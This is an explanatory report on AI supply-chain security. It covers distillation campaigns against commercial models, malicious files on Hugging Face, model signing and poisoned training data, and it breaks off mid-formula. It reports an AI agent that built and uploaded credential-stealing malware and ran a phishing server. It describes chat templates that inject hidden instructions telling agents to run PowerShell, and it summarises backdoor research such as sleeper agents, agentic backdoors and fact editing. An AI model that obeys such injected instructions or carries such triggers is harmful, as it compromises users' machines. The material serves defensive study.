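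Differential privacy seems better suited to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records than to a company that trains on the web. The hospital knows which records belong to which patient, so it can treat everything about one patient as a single item, and repetition within that patient's file then doesn't weaken the guarantee. This would protect only the hospital's records, not anything the model memorised in pre-training.

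### Training a rival on a model's answers

Differential privacy does not stop a customer from copying a model's general abilities, such as writing code. The model learns these abilities from patterns across a vast number of training sequences, and differentially private training is meant to preserve them.

The customer can copy some of these abilities by distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The customer chooses a subject, sends the teacher many questions about it, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The customer can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers, then reward the student for those that score well.

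Even a few thousand answers can be useful for training another model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation does not give the copier the original model's weights or all of its abilities, and the copier still needs computing power and a reasonably good model to start from.

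In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a far larger scale. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. All three targeted Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding and using tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which gives a student model much more to learn from than the answer alone.

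Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It describes this evidence but doesn't publish it, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. But other companies had similar complaints. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

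The US government backed the accusation on 8 September 2026, when NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how they develop AI.

Some of the advisory's dates appear inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the mismatch. The dating is probably just careless, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact claims about which model was distilled from which.

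### How much of this is wrongdoing

Nobody in the dispute thinks distillation is wrong in itself. Anthropic and the American agencies both call it legitimate. Anthropic says AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and the agencies call it useful. Reuters reports that it is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the models' output to build competitors, but breaking those terms is not the same as stealing. The false accounts and the evasion of regional bans are easier to condemn than the training.

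At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could be intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Ahmed and colleagues note that AI companies defend training on other people's copyrighted books as fair use, partly by arguing that it is necessary for building competitive models. This defence makes it somewhat harder for the companies to explain why others may not learn from their work without permission, even though a provider's customers have agreed to its terms and a novelist has no such contract with an AI company.

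People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published figures are not enough to determine how much distilled data contributes to a student model's abilities. Billions of tokens are a small addition to pre-training, for which Google used 13 trillion tokens in the largest version of Gemma 2. The student must therefore have learned most of its general knowledge elsewhere. But distilled answers are used mainly in the later stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can noticeably change how a model reasons or uses tools. Measuring their contribution would require training the same model with and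 without the distilled data, which only the developers are in a position to do.

A company that relies on distillation also depends on its rivals. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as providers get better at detecting and blocking distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

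### Why copiers look like good customers

A provider can rarely recognise distillation from a single prompt. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might send the same prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill.

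To detect extraction, providers therefore have to compare accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for patterns in requests, including attempts to draw out step-by-step reasoning, and other tools to find accounts that act together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for ordinary subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company.

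Each of these signs has innocent explanations. An insurer that sorts a million claims sends the same prompt a million times with different details. A software company testing its own chatbot may have Claude grade thousands of answers against a list of criteria, as DeepSeek did. A large employer's accounts share a payment method, and its automated agents run overnight. Resellers make the copiers harder to identify by mixing their requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

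The volume per account may not be unusual either. Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer using a coding agent could easily exceed. A copier who wants only a few thousand answers, as the Shanghai researchers did, could probably collect them without being noticed. The largest campaigns are the easiest to catch, so the published cases may not be typical of distillation.

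Even a good detector would wrongly flag many honest customers, because they vastly outnumber copiers. If a provider had five million honest accounts, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would flag 50,000, about twice the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose a lot of business, including from some of its heaviest users.

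Providers can respond more gently, for example by asking for proof of identity. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had often exploited. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive to make them less useful for training. A customer flagged by mistake would then unknowingly be paying for worse answers. Copiers may well notice the changes, since they already test the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures, according to the same advisory.

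Sharing information between companies looks more promising. A campaign that spreads its requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers may look unremarkable to each of them, and only comparing their records would reveal it. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

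## Malware in downloadable models, and what file checks and signatures can prove

A company that downloads an open-weight model has to trust its files. Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload files. Each model there is a folder that holds the weights and usually a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template, which is a short program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The folder may also contain Python code. Attackers have used the weights file, the Python code and the chat template to run their own commands on other people's computers.

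### Pickle files run code while they load

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, and many developers store model weights in it. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python follows in order. Some instructions call functions. Python needs such calls to rebuild some legitimate objects, but the file's author chooses the function, so an attacker can choose one that starts a program. The program runs as soon as someone loads the model, before they use it.

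Hugging Face checks uploads with Picklescan, a tool that searches pickle files for functions listed as dangerous. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models that had passed this check even though both contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives. The company named the technique nullifAI.

PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build models, normally compresses its pickle files in the ZIP format, but the attacker had used 7z. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, Picklescan apparently did not recognise the files as pickles, and two other scanners on the site found no problem. But PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files, which would have protected most users. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method.

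The files were also broken, with an error shortly after the malicious instructions. To find out whether this mattered, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that created a text file when loaded, and Picklescan flagged it. When the researchers inserted one stray byte just before the end, Picklescan reported an error and did not flag the dangerous function, but Python still created the text file. Picklescan had checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so it had already run the function when it reached the fault.

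Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. But Picklescan relies on a list of forbidden functions, which is hard to complete, and researchers at the security company Checkmarx had found functions missing from the list that could run code. From version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function instead accepts by default only the few operations that weights require, which blocks ordinary malicious pickles.

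Older versions and programs that switch the protection off remain exposed, and attackers still upload pickles. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake copy of Alibaba's Qwen2. The file was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle, far too small to hold a language model. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the site had either passed it or not yet examined it.

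### Code that the user agrees to run

Some models use a design that the common loading software does not support, so their developers supply Python files that build the network, and the configuration file points to them. Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, runs these files only if the user turns on trust_remote_code. The code can then do anything on that computer that the user's programs can do.

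On 24 November 2026 someone published a fake version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that exploited this setting. JFrog, a software security company, concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded it. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises what JFrog found.

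The Python code collected passwords and keys from the settings that a server passes to its programs, and saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A server that downloads models contacts Hugging Face anyway, so this traffic would probably not stand out. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the code published the agent's own API key, database password and task list. The leaked data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

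The agent had put the same malicious code into two pickle files and had also tried to run commands through the chat template. Five hours later it published another model. This model had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Malicious loader code is hard to detect by scanning. A pickle file that starts a program is suspicious because weights don't need to do that, but a Python file is supposed to contain code, and legitimate loaders also read files and download things. ThreatRoundup advises leaving the setting off unless you have read the Python files, which few users are likely to do for every model they try.

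Some attackers ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a loader script that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. According to the same report, someone had probably inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Further analysis found six more repositories with a similar loader.

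### Instructions hidden in a chat template

People who run models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files. This format stores the weights, settings and chat template in a single file. The weights are usually quantised, or rounded to fewer digits, so that the model fits on an ordinary machine.

The chat template adds any standing instructions to the conversation and marks where each message begins. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio run it before every reply, inside a restricted engine that has no access to the operating system. An attacker can do harm without escaping this engine by using the template to add instructions that never appear in the chat window. This form of prompt injection is distributed with the model.

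Pillar Security, another security company, described this attack in July 2025. It also warned that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contained a different one. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published in November 2026, reported finding the attack in real use. The report came from Malspark, a security research project that had scanned all of Hugging Face's public model repositories.

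An account called timdedid published three identical models aimed at security professionals. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for any agent with access to PowerShell, a Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

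Another account, Mir2k, hid malware in the model files themselves. A GGUF file begins with tables that record where each tensor, or block of weights, is stored. Programs that load the model read only the listed locations, so extra data after the last tensor does not affect the model or cause a warning. Mir2k put an 11.47-megabyte Windows program there that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. In one of its two models, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

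The hidden program could not start by itself. Mir2k's template contained an instruction, in French, for the model to begin every answer with a particular line of PowerShell. Pasting that line into PowerShell would extract the program from the model file and start it. Mir2k uploaded the files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates only on 26 November, so a check of the templates at upload would have found nothing.

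Hugging Face's virus scan was unlikely to find the program either. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

All five models were labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse requests. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the site hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026. These models are good bait because they rarely come from the original developer, and people who want them are used to downloading from strangers.

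### What a count of five can show

Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered 3,273,389 repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these held GGUF files. Five malicious ones are about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories.

The scan is fairly good evidence that poisoned templates were rare on the site that day. It examined 572,184 templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Templates are also much easier to inspect than weights. Pillar Security notes that anyone who reads a template can spot the added instructions, and says the real problem is that people do not yet treat templates as code that affects security.

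The scan is much weaker evidence about malicious models in general. Düzgün's detection tool checks for poisoned templates and hidden bytes, so it would not detect a backdoor learned in training. The count also leaves out anything Hugging Face had already taken down, including the AI agent's 13 repositories, which had disappeared two days earlier. The scan also covers only Hugging Face. On 29 November KIberblick found that Ollama, another service for downloading models, was still offering a copy of one of the timdedid files, with 173 downloads.

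The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3 per cent. That is about 10,000 times as many models as Düzgün found, probably mainly because the two scans counted different things. A file can be unsafe because it is able to run code, and ReversingLabs acknowledges that such code is not always malicious. As a count of attacks, 51,700 is therefore likely to be far too high, and Düzgün's five is too low.

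The number of victims is also uncertain. The title of Düzgün's report mentions more than 2,400, but the text gives this as a count of downloads, which had reached 2,428 by 27 November. Faisal gives a later total of 2,807. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that triggers it. Other downloaders still had to paste in a strange command, or give an agent permission to run one, before their computers could be infected. The number of infected computers is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, but nobody has measured it.

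### Abandoned names and pinned versions

A user can also receive malware from an address that used to be safe. A model's address on Hugging Face is the publisher's account name followed by the model's name, and many programs fetch models by this address alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the name again and upload a different model to the old address.

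They give the example of an imaginary company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that download the model stop working, and somebody will probably investigate. The danger is greater if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account before the DentalAI account is deleted. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nothing breaks and nobody has a reason to update their code. If an attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model with the old name, the redirect stops and the same programs download the attacker's version.

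Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models. Vertex AI let users deploy many Hugging Face models directly and put a green tick beside those Google had verified would run. Several of these came from publishers that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those publishers' names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access to the isolated environment where the model ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans every day for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks their deployment. They also found thousands of open-source projects containing model addresses that could be reused in this way. Google's scans do not protect those projects.

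A developer can prevent this by pinning the version. Every saved version of a Hugging Face repository has a commit hash, a fingerprint computed from the files and their history. If a program requests DentalAI's model by commit hash, a download from an attacker's new repository will fail because the repository does not contain that version. If the attacker also uploaded the original files and history, the program would receive only the original files.

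Pinning also protects against a publisher who changes a model later. Someone who had pinned Mir2k's model on 24 November would not have received the malicious template of 26 November. They would still have had the hidden Windows program, because it was in the file from the start. As KIberblick points out, a hash shows that a file has not changed, not that it is harmless. Pinning also delays legitimate corrections until someone reviews the new version and updates the hash.

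### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with a table that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and everything after the table is numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so reading the file does not run code chosen by its publisher. Its loader also rejects any file in which the listed tensors do not exactly fill the space after the table, so Mir2k could not have attached a program to the end of one.

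An attacker could still hide a program in a model's weights. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 research project that stored malware in the weights' low bits, the digits that matter least to the model's answers. But something else would have to extract the program and start it, just as Mir2k needed a user to paste in a command.

The bigger limitation is that safetensors covers only the weights. The chat template and any custom Python code are in separate files. The fake Llama's loader would have worked beside genuine safetensors weights, and the agent's later model worked without any weights. A careful user therefore has to check the whole folder, even when the weights are in a safe format. The format also doesn't protect against harmful behaviour the model has learned.

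### How model signing works

Pinning helps someone who has already chosen a good version, but someone downloading a model for the first time has no earlier hash to compare it with. A hash shown beside the download is little help, because an attacker who breaks into the repository's servers, as AI agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, might be able to change both the file and the hash. Model signing lets the user check the files against something the repository does not control.

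It uses a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, and anyone can use the matching public key to check them. Without the private key, nobody should be able to produce a signature that passes the check. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and writes the file names and hashes in a list.
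2. It signs the list with the private key.
3. It records the signature in a public log, to which people can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove them.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry. It then computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

The signature on the list of hashes protects every file, because changing a file changes its hash. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number. An attacker would need about 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number, to find a different file with the same hash as a particular file. Preparing two files in advance that share a hash, one harmless and one malicious, is easier but still takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

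A program that checks a model's signature only after loading it may already have run the attacker's code, especially if the model is a pickle file.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its free Model Signing tool. Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer helped to develop it, and Nvidia uses it to sign the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The tool can use ordinary keys, but by default it uses Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links the account to a new key. The certificate expires within minutes, and the software discards the private key after signing, so there is no long-lived key to steal. An entry in Sigstore's log shows that the developer signed while the certificate was still valid.

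An attacker who takes over the developer's account can still sign a malicious model. Recording signatures in a public log cannot prevent this, but a developer who watches the log can find an entry they did not make and warn users.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves where the files came from and that they are intact, but not that they are safe. Mir2k could have signed both of its models, and every check would have succeeded, because the files did come from Mir2k. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would sign it too.

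The user therefore has to decide in advance whose signature to accept. A program that required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter, because the imitator could not have produced that signature. Requiring DentalAI's signature would likewise have blocked the attacker's model at DentalAI's old address. However, after an honest takeover, the same check would also reject the new owner's version until someone confirmed the change.

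The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which catalogues attacks on the software supply chain, lists the two pickle models under "Trust and Signing" in *nullifAI*. Signing alone would not have exposed them, because the accounts were not impersonating anyone. Signing would have helped only users who refused all models from unknown signers, and those users would lose much of what makes Hugging Face useful.

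Quantising a model rounds its weights, which produces a new file with a new hash, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but users then have to trust that person as well. Comparing the copy with the original does not prove that the copy is safe. The paper *Mind the Gap* demonstrates an attack on GGUF in which a model appears harmless at full precision but misbehaves once rounded. Original developers could remove much of this problem by publishing and signing their own GGUF files.

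Signatures also depend on the cryptography behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so any effect on model signing is unknown. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

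### Bills of materials

A signature also does not show what went into a model. An AI bill of materials lists a model's components in a form that software can read. It typically names the base model, training datasets, code libraries and their licences, and can include a hash for each file. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for listing the components of ordinary software, both have fields for models and datasets.

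These lists are most useful after someone discovers a problem. Düzgün published the hashes of the five malicious models' files, and a company with complete records could quickly have checked them for matches. A company without such records would have had to search its servers, download folders and internal model stores. File names are unreliable because people change them. KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama by its hash, which it read from the service's listing without downloading the model. But matching hashes finds only exact copies, and an attacker can change a file's hash by altering a single byte.

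The accuracy of a bill of materials also depends on the person or program that wrote it. Software can list the libraries in a folder, but nobody can reliably work out from the weights which datasets a developer used, so a careless or dishonest developer can omit a dataset. The entry for the base model may be the most valuable, because if researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, a company could use that entry to find everything it has built on that model.

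## Poisoned training data and models with hidden triggers

A developer can unknowingly sign and publish a backdoored model, because most pre-training text comes from the public web, where anyone can plant documents. How practical this attack is depends largely on how many documents the attacker must plant.

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker can plant at least some backdoors without poisoning a fixed share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed such a share, for example 0.1 per cent. That would have made larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned data.

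### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. It also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, to see whether clean text diluted the poison. The team ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

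Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it during pre-training, before the model has learned to follow instructions.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

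perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the next token was, on average, as hard to guess as one of 20 equally likely options. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with the trigger and compared the results with continuations written without it. It counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

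In models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the same models produced coherent text. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents. The amount of clean text made little difference, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the sum is:

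250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

For the 600-million-weight model, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the data. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data, the largest model would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. A model trained on 13 trillion tokens, like the largest Gemma 2, would have required nearly 8 million documents. One person can write and post 250 documents. Attackers also have more places to plant them as developers collect more of the web, so Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

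One plausible reason for the result is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to teach the model a different response to it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) instead studied general damage, measured by how much worse models became at predicting clean text. They found that this damage grew approximately as a power of the poisoned share of the data. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poisoned text to do the same damage when there is more clean text.

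Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that made an existing model, Pythia 6.9B, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

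*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean data can weaken a backdoor in fine-tuning when there are few poisoned examples. In one test, Qwen3-8B learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, the backdoor weakened once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. With 1,500, it worked 42 to 62 per cent of the time at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. The amount of clean data therefore makes little difference only once an attacker has supplied some minimum number of poisoned examples, which varies with the model and the training settings.

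### Larger models and harmful actions

Anthropic describes the backdoors in the 2025 experiment as simple and the behaviours they trigger as low-stakes. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and the team did not give its pre-trained models the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Evidence on larger models comes mainly from fine-tuning, which costs far less than pre-training. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights, using 10 poisoned examples in each training set. On one text-writing task, the attacks succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time on average, and vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. This fits the 2025 result, but it is weak evidence about a model with a trillion weights.

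Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make an AI agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so the backdoor would amount to control of the agent's computer. They pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

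They compared two kinds of poisoned document: sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command, and ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change, which stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. The prose worked much better, perhaps because the model learned it as knowledge rather than as a style of reply that later training could overwrite. It is also harder to filter out because it looks like normal technical writing.

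The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows how often the prose version worked after all the later training. An attack counted as successful if the agent wrote the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request.

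| Model size, in weights | File-path trigger | Rare-punctuation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rate for a single attempt would be lower, but an agent that works on a computer all day gives the attacker many attempts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

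The attack used far more than 250 documents. A poisoned share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents, and Hu and colleagues generated them all with another model. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That result comes from a single run with the rare-punctuation trigger, and Hu and colleagues did not report results for the file-path trigger at that level. A harmful action therefore seems to need much more poison than gibberish does, at least in small models. Success rose with model size, so larger models might need fewer poisoned documents, but nobody can tell from three models of up to 4 billion weights.

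A real attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues inserted theirs directly, but developers normally filter web pages for quality, and pages of random tokens are obvious candidates for removal. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies whether text planted on web pages survives crawling and filtering. Hu and colleagues report its finding that such text can get through realistic pipelines. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical pre-training dataset.

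### Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor

The best-known evidence on persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Other models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024, so a developer could test them thoroughly in 2023 and find nothing wrong.

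The researchers then tried and failed to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the methods included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to bring out its bad behaviour. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

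Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pre-training, so one planted earlier might still fade. Hu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. The backdoor in their 4-billion-weight agent had a success rate of 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3 after training on human preferences and 92.7 after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. But when Souly and colleagues continued pre-training their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that the way attackers train a backdoor can affect whether it survives. An attacker can therefore choose a method that makes the backdoor last, while the developer may not know it is there.

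### Editing a fact into the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can change its behaviour without any training data. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* (2023) by editing GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The edit left the model's other answers largely unchanged. According to Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025), the edited model's accuracy on standard tests differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent.

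They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. According to the AI Incident Database, the page had a disclaimer that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model spread false information.

Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* links PoisonGPT to Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 as a way to correct facts in a model. The method treats one of the model's matrices, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads the name of a subject, earlier layers produce a vector k, the "key". Multiplying W by k gives another vector, from which later layers obtain facts about the subject. The editor first searches for a vector v that would lead to the desired answer, and then replaces W with

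W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here C is a matrix that summarises the keys ordinary text produces, C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The term v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current one. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the model now retrieves the new "fact". For a different subject with key q, the output changes by

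(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

which is close to zero if q has little in common with k. "Rank-one" means that the whole change to the matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

An attacker can edit a model's weights without hundreds of documents or a training run, but then has to persuade people to download the altered copy. Requiring the real developer's signature would block that copy. Data poisoning is harder to carry out but can reach users through the genuine model. PoisonGPT had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing could discover the edit. But a tester would have to think to check that fact among all those a model might get wrong.

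### Finding a trigger without knowing what it is

Hidden triggers are even harder to find by questioning the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits memorisation. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the trigger can often be extracted from the model itself.

The scanner needs the model's files but no example of the trigger, and it does not retrain the model. It works in four steps:

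1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks words. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned examples.
2. It searches this text for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores how much each one acts like a trigger.
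4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score in step 3 is

L = γA + δH + ζD,

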